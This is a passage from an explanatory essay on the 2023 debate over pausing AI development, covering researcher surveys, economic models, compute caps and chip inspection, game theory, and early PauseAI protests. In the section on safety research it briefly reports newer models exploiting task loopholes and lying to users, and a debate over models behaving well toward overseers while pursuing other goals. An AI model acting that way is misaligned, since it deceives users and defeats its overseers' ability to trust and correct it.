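Ng also thought that a pause would do harm, because a model better than GPT-4 would help people build better tools for education and health care. He argued in *Time to push back on AI pessimism* (2023) that ChatGPT was already useful to hundreds of millions of people. The letter would have let them keep using it, and a six-month pause would only have delayed the improvements. Still, delaying a medical advance harms anyone who needs it in the meantime. Ng was less sure about the risk of extinction in June than he had sounded in April. He wrote in *Existential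 risk I don’t get it* (2023) that he felt an "ethical responsibility to keep an open mind" and was looking for people who could explain how AI might cause extinction.

### What AI researchers believed

Prominent researchers were on both sides, so the views of the rest of the field mattered. In October 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues to take a paid survey. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 per cent.

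The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked each person one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly everyone also divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people). The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

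| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that high-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

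The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

Many headlines reported this as a 5 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. But the first three questions also covered permanent disempowerment, so they measured existential risk and not extinction alone. The answers were also inconsistent. A disaster caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than one caused by AI in any way, yet the question about losing control had the higher median. Different people answered the two questions, and the wording seems to have affected their answers. Grace and her co-authors looked for such effects and acknowledge them. They cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk that differed by a factor of nearly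 a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) reported other complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought they had been written from a doomer's perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had taken money from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement very concerned about AI risk.

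Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, defended the method. The invitation had mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the topic. She also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5 per cent, the same as everyone else's. This is strong evidence against the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but it also suggests that many of the estimates were quick guesses.

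The respondents' expertise in AI did not make them good forecasters. As a group, those who estimated when machines could outdo people at every task gave even odds by 2047, but those who estimated the same for every occupation gave even odds only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace argues that the estimates disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried, but she does not claim that they are reliable. The survey is good enough to support her argument, but a government can't use it to determine whether the true risk is 5 per cent or 0.05 per cent.

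The survey offers little evidence that respondents wanted a pause. Asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, about 35 per cent chose a slower pace and 38 per cent a faster one. Only 5 per cent chose "much slower". Far more respondents, 70 per cent, wanted society to prioritise safety research more.

A newer survey appears to contradict these findings. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only about 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk, while malicious use, misuse and misinformation each drew around 10 per cent. Most respondents (87 per cent) thought that AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to the attention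 that extinction gets, and criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they could see the future.

The two surveys conflict less than that suggests, because a researcher can put a 5 per cent chance on catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3 per cent also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4 per cent, with further small categories for advanced AI, safety and disempowerment. Together these come to at most 12 per cent, which would put them level with malicious use or slightly ahead. The sample is also weaker than the reported response rate of 7.6 per cent suggests. That figure counts everyone who opened the survey, but the answers they analysed came from about 4 per cent of those invited.

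AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". Both sets of published answers therefore predate the more capable models of 2025 and 2026 and the higher estimates that some laboratory staff gave publicly in 2026.

### Weighing growth against extinction

People who agree on the size of the risk can still disagree about a pause because they value the benefits differently. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, addressed this problem in a lecture for Markus' Academy (2023) two months after the letter, and published the finished version as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). He imagines a planner who decides, on everyone's behalf, how long to use a technology that makes people richer but might kill them all.

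In Jones's best-known example, which The Digital Speaker's *AI* summarises, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. If the planner stops, the danger ends and incomes stay where they are. Jones finds that the planner may keep going for 40 years. By then there is a one in three chance that everyone has died, and if they have survived, people are about 50 times richer.

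Suppose that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year, which is the value that reproduces Jones's figures. Suppose also that each percentage increase in consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. A year of AI then adds 10 per cent to consumption, worth 0.10 on this scale, but carries a 1 per cent risk of losing something worth 6, an expected loss of 0.06. The gain is larger, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, their lives become more pleasant, so the expected loss rises. It equals the gain when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, which takes 40 years at 10 per cent growth.

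The result depends almost entirely on the second assumption, that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Many economists think the value falls faster, since a person who already has a house, good food and free time may not get much from a second house. If the value does fall faster, the calculation gives very different answers.

| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Planner stops after | Consumption by then | Chance of catastrophe |
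|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| One quarter | 4.5 years | 57% higher | 4.4% |
| One eighth | 2.4 years | 27% higher | 2.4% |

In the lower rows, each further year of growth is worth less than the last, while the risk still threatens everything people have. A rich society should therefore be more cautious than a poor one. This would change if AI also cured diseases, because the planner would then be weighing lives saved against lives at risk, and the benefit would not shrink as incomes rose. If the yearly risk is above about 1.7 per cent, the planner in this example never starts, however much people value being rich.

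Jones's planner chooses when to stop permanently, whereas the letter asked for a delay. "The AI Dilemma", an online post written for effective altruists, extends his model to cover pauses. Its author found an error in the original calculations in 2025, and with the corrected code a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

The numbers above are enough for a rough version of that calculation. Putting off 10 per cent growth by six months leaves people about 5 per cent poorer at any given date than they would have been. That is a loss of 0.05 on a scale where life is worth at least 6, or less than 1 per cent. On these figures, a six-month pause was worth having if it lowered the total chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point, or by less if extra money quickly loses its value as people get richer. Someone who put the whole risk at a tenth of a per cent, as LeCun or Ng might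 have, would have to reject the pause. To support it, someone who accepted the survey's median of 5 per cent would need to believe that six months could remove about a fifth of the danger. The institute never estimated how much its pause would reduce the risk, and Yudkowsky expected six months to achieve very little.

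## Whether a pause could work

Even people who thought AI might kill everyone disagreed about whether a pause would help. In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where members of the movement post and discuss essays. According to a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, *Pause For Thought* (2023), all the participants considered AI dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause would involve, whether it was possible, and whether it would make things better or worse.

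Nobody defended the six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute's letter, although many participants had signed it. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. Supporters of a pause wanted something larger. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests outside Meta's office in San Francisco, favoured a total stop and wanted campaigners to take their case to the public. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), the policy researcher David Manheim dismissed an immediate, temporary pause because nobody could monitor it, let alone enforce it. He wanted every country to pass a law at once that would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. No such regulator existed, so the law would also have given governments a deadline for creating one.

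Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, led the opposition with *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She thought governments were unlikely ever to achieve a worldwide pause. Separately, she thought the system needed to enforce one would bring an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

### How governments would enforce it

Most supporters had much the same plan in mind. Governments would agree on a compute threshold, track the chips that developers need to reach it, inspect the buildings that house them, and set up an international agency to run the system. The plan relies on the small number of companies that can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and that just three firms produce the special memory used with these processors.

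In October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and Akash Wasil published one of the more concrete schemes, *Taking control*. They proposed to prohibit any training run that used more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They described this as around the size of ChatGPT. The cap was lower than the letter's, which allowed anything up to GPT-4. They also wanted a lower "danger threshold", but gave no number for it. A developer planning a training run between the two limits would first have to convince a regulator that the extinction risk was acceptably low. Smaller projects could carry on as before.

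The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution exempt from the cap. It would employ scientists from all member countries at a secure site and run the world's only project to build human-level AI. It would also adjust the thresholds as algorithms improved and maintain a "kill switch", a procedure for ordering companies to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Officials would rehearse the procedure every few months, for instance by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

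Miotti and Wasil imagined one major country adopting a cap and drafting a treaty, a second summit considering the treaty six months after the first, and most of the leading AI powers signing it within a year. Countries that refused would lose access to advanced chips and might face sanctions. No government adopted such a cap. Miotti and Wasil also acknowledged that experts did not know how to show that a powerful system was safe. Until they learned, an honest regulator would have had to refuse every application above the danger threshold.

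Later proposals kept the mechanism but disagreed on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them. Four would ban training above a set limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A later plan by Miotti and others is at the permissive end, as is Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Under Aguirre's proposal, the hardware itself would report to an international agency how much computation it had done.

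The strictest of the four comes from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would put the United States and China in charge. (Aaron Scher's essay in the 2023 debate was titled "It's not obvious that getting dangerous AI later is better".) The treaty would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already used several times the upper limit to train downloadable models such as DeepSeek-R1. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

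Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers build dangerous systems without exceeding the cap. Research is harder to check than compliance with the cap because developing an idea doesn't require large amounts of electricity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to do so, including whistleblowers, automated reviews of computer code, and sting operations.

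### Whether inspectors could catch a violation

Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras in known data centres almost immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviewed other verification methods and found that most needed years of research, though physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because a developer can spread one training run over several sites.

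Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. In one method, the data centre logs its jobs, and inspectors check the log by rerunning a sample of them on a computer that both sides trust. If the logged jobs account for nearly all the hours the chips could have worked, too few hours remain for a secret training run. Another method limits the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model answering questions only has to send out text. Slow connections therefore prevent large-scale training but still let people use existing models.

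Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), several of them at the research organisation RAND, described six layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Governments could start using the human methods with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal people to help it cheat. A determined state could probably get round the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

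Hidden chips are a more serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can recognise. A site with 1,000 can use the sort of cooler used on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit in a shipping container. Sales records help, since researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for even after a more thorough search. They conclude that sites with 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but they could not rule out that a determined state could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

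Whether that is good enough depends on the cap. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. On these assumptions, a hidden site would take the following times to exceed the lowest and highest proposed caps:

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | about 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 79 years |
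| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9½ months |

A violator would need a very large site to break the 10^27 cap in a reasonable time, and inspectors would have a fair chance of finding it. Satellite images aren't enough to enforce the 10^24 cap, because a site too small to recognise in them could break it in a month. This is why Scher and colleagues want almost every AI chip supervised, down to groups of 17. A strict cap requires much more intrusive inspection than a loose one, and even supporters of a loose cap will have to tighten it as algorithms improve.

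The detection estimate is uncertain in both directions. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a reader of Koopmanschap and Barten's online summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, pointed out that some campaigners would let people keep using existing models. Inspectors would then have to pick out forbidden training among a great deal of legitimate activity. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open what governments would do after finding a violation.

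### The race as a game

The prospect of getting caught matters only if the players would rather keep the agreement than lose it. A game like Katja Grace's shows when they would. Two players, either countries or companies, each choose to pause or race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0.

With no danger of catastrophe, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by pausing, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

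Now suppose that if anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both players with −10. A player who races alone gets 4 if there is no catastrophe and −10 if there is, for an average of 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 4 − 14*p*. The other payoffs for outcomes where someone races change in the same way.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player pauses | 3 | −10*p* |
| Player races | 4 − 14*p* | 1 − 11*p* |

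If the rival pauses, the player does better to pause as well once *p* exceeds 1/14, or about 7 per cent. But if the rival races, the player does better to race too, because stopping alone gives up the prize without removing the danger. Racing then beats pausing by 1 − *p*, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. At a 10 per cent risk, for example, two players who both pause have no reason to break the agreement, since racing alone would yield only 2.6. Two players who are already racing can expect −0.1 each, but either would get −1 by stopping alone, so believing in the risk is not enough to make them agree to pause.

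A player also needs confidence that the rival will stop. In this game, pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the rival also pauses is greater than (1 − *p*)/13*p*. When the risk is 10 per cent, the player has to be 69 per cent sure that the rival will pause, compared with 31 per cent when the risk is 20 per cent and 8 per cent when it is 50 per cent. A player who puts the risk at 5 per cent, the median answer to the broadest question in the AI Impacts survey, will race even against a rival who is certain to pause. Campaigners can therefore help by warning about extinction, which lowers the amount of trust an agreement needs, and by calling for inspections, which provide some of that trust.

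In the game, a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If a second racer did make catastrophe more likely, a player might have reason to stop even if the other did not. With a 10 per cent risk from one racer, this happens when a second would raise the total above about 18 per cent. The game also has both players see the same risk. In practice, as the legal affairs site Lawfare observes, each laboratory may believe that it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

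Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a fuller version in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. If the other finds out soon enough, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. Cheating no longer gives an advantage once the chance of discovery reaches 32 per cent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching most of it. But at that rate a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, which is too often for anyone who thinks a single success could kill everybody.

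Gan also found that such an agreement gets harder to keep over time. Chips continue to accumulate during the pause, so a country that breaks out later can move faster. In Gan's main example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to overtake the other at the beginning of the pause, but less than six after two years. Inspectors would then have less time to detect the work, so inspections would have to be more thorough and expensive. After about 19 months, inspection costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of inspection would let the agreement last nearly 32 months, while doubling it would prevent any agreement from the start.

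Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The pattern is more credible than the dates. Any agreement that stops training but lets countries keep installing chips will need better inspection every year. Even with inspectors in place, the game still has its other stable outcome, in which both countries race.

### Hardware overhang

The extra chips could also cause trouble when the pause ends, because developers could use them to make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made in steps. Computing power left unused during the pause is known as hardware overhang.

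Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs normally grows fourfold each year, doubling every six months. After a six-month pause, a developer could train a model with twice the compute of the last one, without anyone having built the models in between. After a one-year pause, the developer could use four times as much compute, and after two years, 16 times as much.

A factor of two is small by the industry's standards, since GPT-4 probably used about eight times as much compute as the next largest model. Belrose herself notes that each increase in compute brings less improvement than the one before. So the overhang is a weak objection to the pause the letter requested, but a serious one to a halt that lasts for years and ends abruptly.

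Belrose calculated the effect differently, assuming that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar buys 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty, but only about 15 per cent more after six months. This is far below a factor of two because training runs have grown mainly through spending, as companies bought more chips and ran them for longer. The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on whether companies keep buying chips during a pause. They might, because they could use the chips to serve customers, but investors might hesitate to pay for enormous data centres whose most ambitious use had become illegal.

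Progress in algorithms would enlarge the jump, since developers would resume with better methods as well as more chips. Governments could shrink it by limiting chip production, though only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would do this. Governments could also raise the compute threshold in stages at the end of the pause, which would bring back the intermediate models that a sudden restart skips.

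Belrose doubted that real governments would manage such a careful exit. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophe came from sudden jumps, because they leave people little time to see what a new system does and correct it. In the comments under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Manheim replied that nobody was proposing to remove every limit at once. That was true of his own plan, but the Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause without saying how fast training should grow afterwards.

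### What safety researchers would lose

Belrose's other main worry was that a pause would make alignment research worse. People rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they have to study it, find its faults and try again. During a pause, researchers could only do this with models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could "already align pretty well". She pointed to the period before 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general-purpose AI to study. In her view, they spent those years on theory that turned out to be useless or misleading, and MIRI itself had admitted that its efforts had failed.

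She was confident about GPT-4 partly because of how developers train such models. Developers can see and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a child's brain. She argued that training would almost surely make a model less likely to secretly plan to kill people, because plotting does nothing to improve its scores. Several commenters replied that a model might behave well towards those with power over it and still have other goals, and the debate did not settle this.

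Later evidence partly supports both sides. Scher and colleagues point to documented cases of newer models, especially those trained to reason step by step, exploiting loopholes in their tasks and lying to users despite their developers' best efforts. Alignment was clearly in worse shape than Belrose had claimed. Yet researchers found these faults by studying models that a pause in 2023 would have prevented, and she had wanted to protect this kind of learning.

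Some participants tried to answer the objection by proposing a later pause. In what Alexander called a "surgical pause", the leading developers would continue until just before AI became dangerous and then stop for as long as their lead allowed. If their closest rival were two years behind, they could spend nearly two years on safety, with far better models to study. But nobody knows at what point AI would become dangerous or exactly how long the lead is, and the conditional pauses that some companies adopted in 2023 have the same weakness. Belrose's objection applies less to a pause beginning in 2026, because researchers would still have models much stronger than GPT-4.

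### Countries that refuse or cheat

A government can stop its own companies but not those in other countries. Belrose predicted that laboratories in pausing countries would secretly rent computers abroad, that the least cautious researchers would take remote jobs with foreign companies, and that other governments would invest heavily to get ahead. Most people who made this objection were thinking of China, and it carried more weight in Washington after the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in early 2025.

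Supporters of a treaty largely accepted the point. Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company might catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone. They estimated that if the United States and China paused together but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Gan's model is slightly more encouraging about a country that stops alone. In the model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to draw level, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. That would allow a short pause without a treaty, though the pause would use up the lead.

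In the 2023 debate, the two sides drew opposite lessons from earlier treaties. Gerald Monroe, a commenter, thought nuclear weapons showed that a pause was impossible, since many countries had built them. Manheim answered that arms treaties had partly worked and that fewer countries had nuclear weapons than would have without the treaties. He also mentioned the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Belrose thought advanced AI would be far more useful than anything governments had agreed to give up, including chemical weapons. Her argument was stronger, because the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals could sell substitutes, while there is no obvious substitute for a lead in AI. Manheim said afterwards that Monroe had convinced him a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued.

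Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy, considered a pause unworkable. In June 2026 his group, the Internet Governance Project, repeated an argument it had first published in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*. A moratorium would need every government and every computer company to obey. The major powers would not trust one another enough to stop, would not want foreigners inspecting their best technology, and would have a strong incentive to cheat. Even if inspectors reliably caught a large country cheating, the others would have no way to make it comply. The group had earlier tried to create a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and had found it easier to work out what such a body should do than to get rival states to commit to it.

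Mueller is right that nobody could force China or the United States to obey. But nobody could force Washington and Moscow to obey nuclear arms treaties either, and they still kept several for years because each preferred the limits to what would follow if the treaties collapsed. In the game above, the punishment for cheating is that the other player starts racing again. This threat deters cheating between countries that both fear the race and can restart quickly. It fails unless both think the risk is high enough to prefer a shared pause, and on present evidence neither government does. Mueller's argument is therefore strong as a prediction about governments with their current beliefs, but it does not show that a pause would remain impossible if those beliefs changed.

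### Surveillance and concentrated power

Mueller added that an effective moratorium would require "systematic surveillance and control" of computing around the world. The amount of surveillance needed depends on the cap and how long it lasts. In 2023 only a few companies could train anything larger than GPT-4, and officials could have visited all their data centres. If dangerous models keep needing less compute, governments will eventually have to monitor small businesses and perhaps individuals. Alexander expected that people would one day be able to train advanced AI on laptops, and governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or give up. He thought a total stop might gain a few decades at most.

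Matthew Barnett, another contributor to the 2023 debate, feared that governments would choose to keep restricting AI development. He pointed out that some temporary moratoria had become permanent, including the one on nuclear tests above ground, and that safety rules had almost halted the construction of nuclear power stations without any formal ban. He thought an AI pause with no end date would either collapse and release all the accumulated overhang or need increasingly harsh international pressure to survive. He was more open to a licensing system.

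Quintin Pope argued that AI already tends to concentrate power, because it could give dictators and corporations workers more loyal than any human. He thought rules that reserved advanced AI for a few supposedly safe organisations would make this worse. MAGIC is an extreme case, since it would be the only body allowed to build the most powerful systems and would also decide what everyone else could build. Miotti and Wasil expected it to be under democratic control but did not explain how member governments, some of them undemocratic, would provide that.

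Supporters of a halt take these worries seriously but still favor one. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk" but consider the present course riskier, because a government or company that got superintelligence first could have more power than any inspectorate. As safeguards, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors leave small computing projects alone and check models without revealing their secrets, and that several parties be required to approve any action that shuts down someone's chips. These measures would limit abuse in an agreement about very large training runs. They offer less protection under a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP, because governments can't enforce such a cap while leaving small projects alone.

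Alexander thought it "silly to worry about world dictatorships", since international treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't comply. He was more concerned about doing without AI for too long. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but thought a world without AI had a better than even chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. He saw this as a reason to keep pauses short and well timed. This argument would carry little weight with Yudkowsky, who put the danger from AI far higher.

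Supporters of a longer halt have to say what would end it. A 2026 commentary published by the National University of Singapore raised this objection to a renewed call from Anthropic for a pause: "a pause toward what, exactly?" Scher and colleagues would wait, potentially for decades, until developers could build superintelligence safely. But if researchers still can't demonstrate that a system is safe, such a halt has no foreseeable end, and governments would have to keep up the inspections while the technology became cheaper.

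## From the extinction statement to the first AI safety summit, May to November 2023

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, had shared a Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023), he thought researchers should slow AI development until they understood the risks better. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he went slightly further, telling scientists to make sure they were in control of AI before expanding it. Taken literally, that would be a pause, though he gave no date or threshold for it.

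Hinton denied that he had left Google to criticise it. In a tweet reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), he wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He added that Google had "acted very responsibly".

Hinton's departure made the warning harder to dismiss because he had helped to invent the technology and had given up his job to talk about its dangers. Musk, by contrast, was starting a rival company, and Yudkowsky worked outside the industry. But Hinton's departure did not show that he was right, since LeCun had won the same prize for the same work and thought the opposite.

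### One sentence and no demands

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter.

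The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It hoped to make this easier by showing worried experts how many others were worried too. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously expressed such fears only in private.

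Hendrycks left policies out of the statement because he wanted to unite people who disagreed about what form the danger would take and what to do about it. He thought "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. The March letter had combined a long list of worries with one specific demand, and some people had signed it while disagreeing with the demand. Because the center's statement named only one worry and made no demands, its signatures are better evidence that people took extinction seriously, although a signatory could have put the chance at 1 per cent or at 50.

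More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, and the Center for AI Safety checked each name by email or personal contact. Bill Gates and Sam Altman, whose signatures pranksters had forged in March, signed this time. Hinton, Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. LeCun and Meta's leaders did not sign.

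### Why company heads could sign

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had continued their work after the March letter, which Altman had criticised. Their chief executives could sign the new statement without changing any plans. An executive might believe that extinction was a real danger but keep working because he thought safety research at his own company was the best protection, or because he thought a more careless developer would build the technology first if he stopped.

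Some who signed the statement may have wanted regulation other than a pause. Earlier in May, Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and asked to work with the government to prevent that. He supported requiring developers of the largest models to have a government licence. A week before the statement, he and two other OpenAI executives had proposed cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research, and an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. All of these measures would have allowed OpenAI to continue training larger models under supervision.

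Some critics suspected that the executives wanted rules that would favour their own companies. A large company can easily afford the lawyers and tests a licence requires, but a small competitor may not. Others thought the statement was publicity. *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (Khatsenkova, 2023) reports that Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, mocked it as technology leaders overpromising their product. Timnit Gebru, one of the March letter's critics, objected to hearing about the danger from people who had put billions of dollars into the companies causing it.

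The suspicion about licences is plausible in Altman's case, because OpenAI was well placed to get one. It is a much weaker explanation for why Hinton, who had just left Google, and more than 100 professors of AI signed. An executive can also sincerely fear extinction while wanting a convenient law. Company heads' willingness to sign a public statement doesn't show what they would give up.

Politicians took notice quickly. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, who had laughed at the idea of extinction a few months earlier, now said that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. In an article that year, Otto Barten, who ran a non-profit called the Existential Risk Observatory, and the campaigner Joep Meindertsma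 noted that the UN secretary-general had echoed the warning and that Sunak was putting £100 million into AI safety research. They used this support to argue for a pause, a step Hendrycks had deliberately avoided.

### PauseAI

Meindertsma ran a software company in the Netherlands and had worried about AI since reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In May 2023 he took a break from his job and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. The March letter inspired the group's name, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). He told Khatsenkova that he saw "a real chance" that someone would invent a superintelligent machine within a couple of months.

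His more specific fear, that AI would learn to find security flaws unknown to a program's own makers and might use them to shut down power grids, was a better prediction. By September 2026, when *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported on Pause AI's British branch, AI agents that had hacked companies were prominent in the news.

In a press release for a protest in Brussels, PauseAI (2023) argued that governments had to impose a pause because companies would not risk their competitive position by stopping voluntarily. It said governments also had to act together, because countries compete too and none would want to stop first. The group therefore asked governments, and the European Union in particular, to hold a summit and agree on a moratorium there.

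PauseAI's demands for what should follow are stricter than its name suggests. They include:

- a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems;
- an international AI safety agency similar to the IAEA;
- permission to train new general systems only if their safety can be guaranteed;
- permission to release them only if they have no dangerous capabilities.

The third demand made the pause open-ended, because nobody knew how to guarantee the safety of such a system. In practice, PauseAI's proposal was closer to the shutdown Yudkowsky wanted than to the six-month pause in the letter.

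The press release also overstated how worried AI researchers were. PauseAI wrote that half of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance that superhuman AI would end humanity, and asked who would board a plane if half its engineers thought it that likely to crash. The figure appears to come from the 2022 survey that the Future of Life Institute had cited in April, in which extinction was only an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. PauseAI was more justified in quoting Altman and Gates on the danger, since both signed the extinction statement a week later.

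### The first protests

PauseAI protested outside a Microsoft office in Brussels on 23 May, choosing Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Fortune describes this as the group's first protest, but PauseAI's website lists two earlier ones, outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

The organisers in London had hoped for up to 30 people. They planned to stand on the pavement with placards, talk politely to DeepMind employees and perhaps wear costumes. Joseph Miller, who later became director of PauseAI's British branch, told Foot that Alistair Stewart organised the first protest and that only the two of them came.

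PauseAI had nearly 300 members by the middle of June. Its list of events for 2023 has 14 entries up to the start of November, including protests in Melbourne and outside the United Nations building in New York, though the group says two of the 14 were not officially its own. The largest was an international protest on 21 October. The announcement, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, listed planned events at seven locations in six countries.

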